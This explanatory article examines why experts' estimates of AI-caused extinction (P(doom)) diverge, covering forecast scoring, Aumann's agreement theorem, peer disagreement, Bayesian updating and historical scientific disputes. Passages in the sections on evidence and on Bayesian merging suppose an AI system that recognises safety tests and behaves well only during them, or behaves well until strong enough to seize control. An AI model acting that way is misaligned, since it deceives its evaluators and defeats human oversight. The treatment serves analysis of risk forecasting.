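# Expert disagreement and uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk

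## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause very great harm. Most of the public argument is about existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. People in the field call a person's own probability of such an outcome P(doom). The term was insider jargon until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. No such catastrophe has ever happened, and well-informed people give probabilities ranging from well under 1% to 50% or more.

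### The range of views in late 2026

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution and formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an estimate near the top of the range. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit in October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high" in a video testimonial, described in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

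Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He agreed with Coxon's post in a reply and put his own figure above 10% "within the next decade" (quoted in full in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) agreed with Hinton's second remark and asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

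Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He argued in Seoul in October that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The cognitive scientist Marcus rejects outright the idea of human extinction by 2030 (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

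Neither LeCun nor Marcus gives a probability for these views. Low probabilities come mostly from organised forecasting. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median probability for an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. The institute's panel of human experts had given a lower probability.

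### Different events, deadlines and conditions

These statements concern several events and deadlines. Some of the starkest warnings include no probability. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI.

| Forecaster | Probability | Event | Deadline | Source |
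|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none; the next 2–10 years decide | Irving |
| Alex Turner, October | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | EconoTimes |
| Alex Turner, September | roughly one in three | AI takeover | none given | EconoTimes |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Zeteo |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none given | The Jerusalem Post |
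| Paul Christiano | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "very near term" | Chivers |
| Four AI models (median) | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | end of 2030, 2050, 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The word "catastrophe" covers very different losses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and humanity can still recover. Its examples include mass unemployment and crippling cyberattacks, which might kill few people. It reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never regain its full potential, including extinction, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute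 requires about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and puts disempowerment in a separate question. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI.

The choice of event matters because some of these events include others. If AI directly causes human extinction, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than the institute's catastrophe by the same date. Hubinger gives extinction more than 10% by 2036, while the AI models' forecast for the much broader event is 6% by 2050, so using a common definition would widen the gap between them. When P(doom) includes disempowerment, a common definition could instead narrow the gap, because someone who expects AI systems to take control without killing many people could consistently report a high P(doom)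 and a tiny probability of the institute's catastrophe.

News coverage often doesn't specify the event being forecast. In Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), "risk to humanity" could mean a threat to human survival, critical infrastructure or livelihoods, all of which appear in the article's summary.

Restating a forecast can also change its deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restated it a few lines later as "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over time, 10% in ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so keeping the 10% with the earlier deadline more than doubles the implied yearly risk. For the same event, the AI models' median forecast is 26 times as high with a 2100 deadline as with a 2030 deadline.

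A forecast also includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. "It depends on what we do next," Turner said of his one-in-three estimate. Suppose a person thinks the risk is 60% if development continues at full speed and 6% if the leading companies slow down, and considers the two equally likely. That person will report 33%, and so will someone who believes the risk is 33% whatever the policy. Conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), can distinguish these views. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its AI models for some conditional forecasts. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the following six months than it had forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

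### What a dispute can be about

Two people who argue over a P(doom) may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, whether it would cause a catastrophe, how bad the possible outcomes are, or what anyone should do. The number mixes the first two. If only very powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe by 2036) = P(powerful AI by 2036) × P(catastrophe by 2036, given powerful AI by 2036).

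A forecaster who thinks such AI has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, reports a 10% risk. Another who puts those chances at 90% and 11% also reports about 10%, even though the two disagree sharply about both factors. Marcus treats the factors separately. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, does not exist yet but presumably will. His stronger objection is to the second factor, because he has never seen a careful account of how a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would manage to do it. That objection would still apply if the AI companies were right about the timing.

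People who agree on the probability of an outcome can still disagree about how bad it would be. Gowers points out that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure includes only people now alive, and counting future generations would make it far larger without changing the probability. Grey and Segerie list futures on which reasonable people could differ even more, such as one in which everybody is safe and comfortable but AI does all the work that used to give life a purpose. Whether that future counts as "doom" is a moral question, which forecasting cannot answer.

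What to do about the risk is a separate question, and experts disagree on that too. Coxon and Hubinger both take seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, while Hubinger has stayed and believes the company is trying its best. Irving wants a pause in AI development, and Turner wants to slow only the largest training runs. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, which he counts among the real dangers.

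### Two kinds of uncertainty and one kind of number

Uncertainty can come from lack of knowledge (epistemic) or from chance in the process itself (aleatoric). If a coin is bent and we don't know which side it favors, 50% is a reasonable probability for heads before the first toss, but a few hundred tosses might move that estimate to 70%. The estimate for an ordinary coin also starts at 50%, but more tosses won't move it far because the uncertainty comes from the toss itself.

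Estimates of AI catastrophe mostly reflect the first kind of uncertainty. Whether a given way of training AI produces systems with dangerous goals is a fact that people do not yet know, though chance also plays a part through accidents, elections and wars. Irving claims no precision for his 50% and explicitly offers it as a sign that several basic debates about AI remain open. He also makes the separate, stronger prediction that these debates will stay open until it is too late to change course, even if evidence could in principle reduce the uncertainty.

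Nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes, so a figure such as "one in three" is usually interpreted as a degree of belief. This interpretation goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that such beliefs could be measured by the bets a person would accept. A person whose probability is one in three should pay up to 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, which is equivalent to accepting odds of two to one against. The bets must also be consistent, since someone who would pay 40 cents for a ticket on the event and 70 cents for a ticket against it would spend $1.10 to collect exactly a dollar. But a person at 1% and a person at 50% can both meet this requirement. Bets on extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to cash the winning ticket. Turner's one in three is a degree of belief of this kind. He described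 it as an intuitive judgment that draws on his experience in AI safety, with no formal model behind it.

Forecasters normally anchor such judgments on a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in similar past cases. An insurer, for example, can look up how many houses burn down in a year. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so a base rate estimate depends on what forecasters count as a trial, meaning an occasion when one could have occurred. After n trials without an occurrence, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in n + 2 chance of an occurrence in the next trial. Counting each of the roughly 70 years since AI research began as a trial gives about 1.4% for the coming year, while counting each of the 300,000 years of human existence gives about one in 300,000. Neither reference class is clearly right, because AI able to threaten everyone would be new in both.

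### Calibration and the Brier score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose studies made forecasting skill measurable, found that many experts made predictions too vague to check. To fix this, Harford writes, forecasters should tie each prediction to something objective, then "set a deadline and wait". Once enough questions have resolved, meaning that their answers are known, we can assess two properties of a forecaster.

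Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on accuracy as a whole. For each question, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all questions:

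Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)².

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. If a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen, each of those eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the two that don't happen adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 1.6, which divided by ten events gives a score of 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because every forecast is off by 0.5 and 0.5² = 0.25.

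The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so moving a forecast away from the true chance worsens the score on average. The second term comes from the randomness of the event and doesn't depend on p. When q is 80%, it is 0.16, and our forecaster could do better only by learning something about which two events would fail.

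Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If ten of twenty questions will come out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but is useless to anyone who needs to know which ten. A second forecaster says 80% for ten of the questions, eight of which come true, and 20% for the other ten, two of which do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.16, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability researchers call discrimination or resolution. A third forecaster who sorted the questions the same way but said 99% and 1% would score worse than the second, at about 0.20, because of overconfidence.

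All of this needs many questions with known answers. P(doom) is only one question, and people can score it only if the answer is no. A forecaster who said 1% will then always beat one who said 33%, whichever of them had reasoned better. Survival would also be weak evidence for one forecast over the other. If humanity is still here in October 2036, the 1% forecaster will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Turner 67%, so it was only about 1.5 times as probable on the first view as on the second (a likelihood ratio of 1.5).

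One way around the difficulty is to forecast smaller harms that people would live to record. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard includes AI incidents at thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Harford finds this promising because small losses might provide evidence about large ones. That inference holds only if both have the same causes. A good record of forecasting cyberattacks would give little reason to trust a forecast about an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

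### Who counts as an expert

Tetlock's research began after he noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War. As Harford (2026) retells it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, their disagreement raised the question of what "expert" meant. In the argument over AI, people apply the word to several groups with different kinds of knowledge.

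Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and what limits them, but Hinton and LeCun, who won the same prize for related work, still disagree about the risk. AI safety researchers such as Hubinger and Nanda have studied the feared failures most closely, but people who think the danger is trivial are unlikely to choose that job, so the group's average opinion partly reflects who joined. Marcus says technical staff at AI companies have no special understanding of how wars or societies work, which a forecast of extinction requires. Economists know more about how fast new technologies spread and how institutions respond, but few of them have studied how an AI system might escape control.

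Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for high measured accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. "Superforecaster" is the only one of these titles that people earn by having their forecasts scored. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Alexander considers it an open problem how far that success will carry over to less conventional questions.

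Some of these groups have a track record on the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results bear on when powerful AI will arrive, but no group has a track record on whether it would then kill billions of people.

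## What disagreement between informed people shows in theory

The claim that nobody can settle a question can mean several things. When experts without a track record give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, their disagreement is much better evidence for some of these things than for others.

### What it means for a question to stay open

Persistent disagreement among informed people shows that a question is unresolved, meaning that nobody has yet found an answer such people accept. This is true almost by definition, and any other conclusion needs further argument.

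Disagreement among informed people gives some support to the claim that today's evidence is too weak to settle the question, because strong evidence tends to lead people to agree. But people also disagree when they have seen different parts of the evidence, when some of them have misread it, or when they have something to gain from one answer. In mathematics, specialists can disagree for decades about whether a conjecture is true, even though the proof needs no new observations, only reasoning that nobody has yet worked out.

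Someone might instead mean that the answer will come too late to act on, as Irving predicts for several basic debates over AI. That prediction may be right, but it needs its own argument about how fast evidence will arrive and which decisions are irreversible. We can learn very little about either from experts' current disagreement.

Finally, a question might be unresolvable in principle, meaning that no evidence or reasoning could ever answer it. One example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel proved in 1940 that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Disagreement among mathematicians could not have established this without a proof. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a different sort of question, because events will have settled it by 2101. The moral questions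 mixed into P(doom) are better candidates for being unresolvable in principle.

### Why ideal reasoners could not agree to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the best-known theoretical result on disagreement. It considers two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and revise them correctly as they learn different things. If their revised estimates for some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have not shown each other their evidence.

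Common knowledge requires that both people know each other's estimates, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. A small example shows why the extra layers matter. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is card 4. If the card is 1, Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate in advance, but they still disagree.

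Ann and Bob now share their estimates in turn. Bob says one in three, so everyone knows that the card is not 4. Ann repeats her 50%. If she had seen the upper pair, she would now know that the card was 3 and would have said zero, so Bob can rule out 3. He moves to 50%, and they agree.

The proof generalises this. Ann's estimate is the same for every private observation consistent with what is common knowledge between her and Bob. It therefore equals the average of her estimates over those possibilities, which is the shared prior probability of the event given what is common knowledge. The same holds for Bob, so their estimates are equal.

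Aumann's own example, a coin of unknown bias, shows that a probability estimate alone doesn't reveal how much evidence it is based on. Two people each start by treating every bias as equally likely, then toss the coin privately. One head in one toss puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so do three heads in four tosses. If the two people tell each other "2/3" and "1/3", they therefore don't know how far to move until they learn, or work out from further exchanges, how many tosses each estimate is based on. If the 2/3 came from a single toss and the 1/3 from one head in four, the combined evidence gives 3/7, or about 43%. A P(doom) estimate also doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it.

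Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used Aumann's theorem to argue against agreeing to disagree. In a passage from their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted by Econlib (2015), they describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They also concede that the theorem rests on many strong assumptions.

AI experts fail to meet most of the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. Their published probabilities often concern different events and deadlines, so there may be no single event to agree about. They can read each other's numbers, but each may doubt that the other was sincere, reasoned well, or took the last round of objections into account, and any such doubt prevents the common knowledge that the theorem requires. Aumann mentions systematic errors of the kind that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented, and Tversky suggested to him that people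 disregard information they find unpleasant.

The most disputed assumption of Aumann's theorem is that people have common priors. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he was right, every lasting disagreement comes from unshared information or someone's error, but if people can rationally hold different priors, they can disagree permanently even with the same information and no mistake on either side.

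### Whether to move towards a peer

Philosophers also ask what a person should do when an epistemic peer disagrees with them. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as competent on the question as they are. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people feel that both should become much less confident and check again.

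Adam Elga defended this reaction in 2007. On his "equal weight view", you should think a peer as likely to be right as you are before you look at the details of a dispute. He argued that if you favoured your own answer whenever the two of you differed, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you had been right in most of them and were the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. Elga found that absurd. Catherine Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, lists Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and Christensen as philosophers who also think that a peer's dissent weakens the grounds for one's belief.

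Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that if you have assessed the evidence correctly, someone else's mistake about it gives you no reason to change your mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement separates three claims in his argument: that a proposition is true, that the evidence supports it, and that a competent peer believes it because of that evidence. Kelly accepted that the peer's belief is evidence about what the evidence supports, but denied that it is further evidence about the proposition. He later allowed peers' opinions some weight alongside the original evidence, but kept his central point. If the evidence supports 20% and a peer misreads it as supporting 80%, a rule that moves both people to 50% gives the misreading as much influence as the correct reading.

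Kelly's objection is hard to answer as a claim about what the evidence supports, but it is less useful as advice, because people who misread the evidence also feel sure that they read it correctly. The equal weight view also has problems. Equally able philosophers reject it, so its supporters should, by their own rule, become less confident in it. It could also discourage the minority of scientists who keep working on an unpopular idea long enough to find out whether it is true, though this problem is smaller than it looks because scientists can pursue an idea they consider improbable.

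Elga himself pointed out the more serious limit for AI. In disputes such as the one over abortion, people who disagree on the main question also disagree on dozens of connected ones. Each side's own views therefore give it reasons to think the other less reliable, so neither regards the other as a peer. Someone who expects AI to seek power, hide its aims and improve very quickly will think a sceptic is wrong on all three points before the two compare their estimates of P(doom).

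This debate rests on the one that Harsanyi's argument raised, about whether a given body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief. Some philosophers hold that it does, a thesis known as uniqueness. Roger White defended it by asking what would be wrong, if the evidence permitted several beliefs, with taking a pill that installs one of them at random. Permissivists reply that evidence supports a degree of belief only when combined with a prior view of which hypotheses are simpler or more plausible, and that nobody has found a rule that fixes those views for everyone. The base rate for an AI catastrophe illustrates their point, since forecasters can count trials from the start of AI research or from the start of human existence, and neither choice is clearly irrational.

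Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, is a purer test because nearly all the evidence is published mathematics. Its central question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In William Gasarch's polls, the share of researchers who said the two differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, and to 99% among experts, according to the blog post *guess which way* (2024). But researchers who give the same answer can have very different degrees of confidence in it. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, gave P = NP a 20% chance, and Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2018), called that nearly 20% too high. It is hard to identify a fact that only one of them had.

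If permissivism is right, there may be no single correct P(doom) for today's evidence, although the catastrophe either will or won't happen. Whether or not permissivism is right, forecasters can be criticized if their probabilities contradict each other or their earlier forecasts were inaccurate.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

Even people who reason perfectly and interpret every piece of evidence in the same way can take a long time to agree. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.12% and the median worried participant gave it 20%. Suppose that two people with these views see a piece of evidence that both think is 20 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

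new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The sceptic's odds rise from 0.0012 to 0.024, a probability of about 2.3%. The worried person's odds rise from 0.25 to 5, or about 83%. They have both responded correctly to the same fact, and the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 81. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 208, exactly as before, because multiplying both by 20 leaves the ratio unchanged. More independent evidence of the same strength has this effect:

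| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 83% | 81 |
| 2 | 32% | 99% | 67 |
| 3 | 91% | 99.95% | 9 |

An observer who measured the gap in percentage points after the first piece of evidence would conclude that the two were moving further apart, even though they were on their way to near-agreement. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would almost close the gap at once, taking them to about 0.006% and 1.2%.

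Strong evidence may be rare. Suppose a worried person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. Both agree that a certain alarming observation has a 40% chance of turning up in a given year if a catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it is not. The worried person would then put the chance of seeing it that year at only about 10%, and the sceptic at about 2%. If the year passes without it, the worried person's forecast should fall to 13% and the sceptic's to 0.07%. Two people who barely change their forecasts over a few months may be stubborn, or they may not have seen evidence that warrants a large change.

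This assumes they agree on the likelihood ratio. If the sceptic thinks the observation is only twice as probable under the catastrophe, the sceptic ends at 0.24% while the worried person still goes to 83%. The ratio of their odds grows from 208 to about 2,080, so they are further apart in both odds and percentage points.

### When opinions merge and when they do not

The table suggests that enough shared evidence will always bring people together. The statistician Leonard Savage put forward a strong version of this idea in 1954: a person who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when two people's opinions merge. Its main condition is that the two agree on which events have zero probability. According to the summary in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement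 under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), they will then eventually make the same predictions about how often they will see each kind of evidence.

The condition matters because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. The sceptic at 0.12% meets the condition, as does anyone else whose probability is tiny but above zero.

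The conclusion is limited, however, because two people can agree about everything they will observe and still disagree about what causes it. Suppose two engineers both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. A safe system passes every safety test. A dangerous one fails one test in a hundred, unless it can recognise tests and behave well in them, in which case it always passes too. The first engineer thinks a dangerous system has a 1% chance of having this ability, and the second thinks the chance is 50%. After the system passes thousands of tests, both are almost certain that it will pass the next one, but the first thinks there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous and the second thinks there is a 33% chance. Further passes will barely change either estimate.

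In the standard theory, people know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and his two co-authors let people be slightly unsure of these probabilities, and proved that for every standard model, some vanishingly small amount of this uncertainty produces large, permanent disagreement. Each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't. This happens because a belief depends in the long run on how strongly you expected the observed pattern if one hypothesis is true, divided by how strongly you expected it if the other is. Two people can have nearly identical views of the evidence and still have very different ratios.

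In one example, a university president learns that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Five papers there make a candidate for promotion look better than three would, but two thousand would make the president doubt that description of the journal. Past some point, more evidence of the same type changes what people think of the evidence itself, and people with different priors will reach that point after different amounts of evidence.

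The result shows that agreement can fail under some forms of slight uncertainty, not that it usually does. Agreement survives if people treat big surprises about the meaning of evidence as extremely improbable, with probabilities that fall off as fast as in a bell curve. It breaks down if those probabilities fall off more slowly. The paper also shows that opinions can come very close together for long periods before they separate again, so a temporary consensus doesn't prove that a dispute is over.

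### Disagreement about what counts as a reason

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005, first published in 1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that no rational procedure can resolve some disagreements. Normal arguments work because people share many beliefs, including beliefs about how to settle a disagreement. If two people disagree over which baseball player hit more triples last year, they can look it up, and there is no point in arguing with someone who won't accept the record book. A disagreement is deep when these background commitments, which Fogelin called framework propositions, themselves conflict. For example, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can accept all the same biology and still differ over whether a fetus is a person.

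Fogelin added that deep disagreements need not be common, and that a dispute can be heated, or impossible to settle in practice, without being deep. One party might just be stubborn. Larry Wright distinguished Fogelin's claim that argument cannot resolve deep disagreements from his claim that no rational means can. The distinction matters for factual questions, because an observation may settle a dispute that argument could not.

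Feldman (2005) rejected Fogelin's conclusion in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, arguing that two people who find that neither has the better case can rationally resolve their dispute by both suspending judgment. Henderson (2020) replied that this resolution is superficial and that Fogelin was after something more substantial. Henderson's objection has some force for forecasting, because a government deciding whether to permit a training run has to act on some probability, and suspending judgment doesn't supply one.

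Part of the argument over AI looks like a clash of frameworks, in which the two sides disagree about where the burden of proof lies. People who start from history, in which no technology has ever wiped out humanity, want strong evidence before they take the idea seriously, while those who start from an argument about what a system much smarter than people could do want strong evidence before they call it safe. But both sides accept that AI systems can be tested and that predictions about them can fail, so they agree on at least some of the ways to check their views, unlike the parties to Fogelin's abortion debate.

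### Disputes that ended

Experts can disagree for decades about a question that evidence later settles, as they did about continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Geologists in South Africa, who knew the southern rocks and fossils at first hand, were often more sympathetic. The dispute remained unsettled until the 1960s, when ships towing magnetometers found matching stripes of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new sea floor formed there and spread outwards. Within a few years most geologists had changed their minds.

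Someone in 1930 would have been about right to conclude that the available evidence could not settle the dispute over continental drift, and wrong to conclude that no evidence ever could. But few urgent decisions depended on the answer, so a delay of fifty years did little harm.

In the dispute over the age of the Earth, nearly everyone was wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, treated the planet as a solid ball that had started out molten and had been losing heat by conduction ever since. Its age then follows from the starting temperature T, the rate G at which the ground gets warmer with depth, and the speed κ at which heat spreads through rock:

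age = T² / (π × κ × G²).

The formula gives an age of just under 100 million years, assuming a starting temperature of 7,000 °F, a rise of 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth, and a thermal diffusivity of 400 square feet a year. Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years and later argued for the low end. Charles Darwin and many geologists had argued for a much older Earth, but by the 1890s much of the profession had accepted about 100 million years. In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that if heat moves more easily in the Earth's interior than in its crust, the planet could be billions of years old. Radioactive dating later confirmed an age of about 4.5 billion years, more than ten times the top of Kelvin's range.

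A compromise between Kelvin and the geologists would not have helped, because the Earth is older than almost every estimate either side was proposing by the end of the nineteenth century. Kelvin's error was in his model, so the range he calculated from it did not account for that error.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is a more recent test. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a computer can solve the puzzle easily. Khot conjectured that if only *nearly* all of them can, it is in general intractably hard to find a solution that satisfies even a small fraction. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in the field.

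Specialists were divided over the Unique Games Conjecture. In Windows on Theory's *Truth vs Proof* (2012), the complexity theorist Boaz Barak chose it as a case study because, unlike P versus NP, it had no consensus behind it. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* describes his method for such questions, which was to picture the simplest world in which the answer is yes and the simplest in which it is no, and to bet on whichever is much nicer. Experts can apply that test to the same theorems and reach different answers, as a permissivist would predict. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance of a proof by 2030 at 30%, on stanulamstan's question *Will the Unique Games Conjecture be proved by 2030?*. That number combined doubts about whether the conjecture was true with doubts about whether anyone would prove it.

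On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, had never doubted the conjecture, though many colleagues did. Moshkovitz described the construction as a "completely new bizarre code". Neither side had persuaded the other. The new proof settled the question using only what had been available to mathematicians in 2002.

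These cases do not show that most long disputes end well, because disputes that ended are easier to recall than disputes that nobody could settle. Some disputes are still going. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, while agreeing on what their instruments will show. Acemoglu and his co-authors described this situation, in which people agree on every prediction but still disagree about the explanation.

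### When agreement misleads

Agreement can be weak evidence that people have found the right answer, just as disagreement can be weak evidence that a question has none. Aaronson's list of the results that OpenAI released on October 6 includes L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Nobody had seriously doubted this. But the list also includes the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and its answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected.

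| Question | Opinion among specialists | Answer in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | no serious doubt that it was true | true |
| Unique Games Conjecture | divided | true |
| Unitary synthesis | most expected "no" | yes |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | widely believed | false |

3-SAT is the problem of setting switches to satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed in the worst case grows as 2 to the power *cn* for *n* switches and some fixed *c* above zero. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI proof that this is false. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero once *n* is large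 enough.

Researchers had long accepted the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*. Those papers did much less to confirm it than their number suggests. A typical one proved that *if* the hypothesis holds, then some other problem is also hard. Finding one of these consequences to be false would have refuted the hypothesis, so the papers did test it a little, but mostly they shared an assumption rather than adding independent evidence for it. The main evidence was that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm, and such an algorithm turned out to exist. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed to another a month later. Fortnow adds that the consequences drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, though they have lost this support.

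The agreement was never complete. The blog post *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) had already described both the Unique Games Conjecture and the exponential-time hypotheses as having "gone less clear", and the doubts turned out to be justified for only one of them. The post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) discussed whether an evenly split field should expect a longer wait, and noted that there was hardly any data. Here the wait was not longer, since the conjecture that divided specialists stood for 24 years and the hypothesis most of them believed stood for 27.

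Two days after the refutation was released, Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to help check and explain the result, as 许 (2026) reported in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Complexity theorists could give up a belief they had held for nearly thirty years within days because they all accept the same test, a proof that anyone can check. People who disagree about AI catastrophe have no such test for their main question.

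## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

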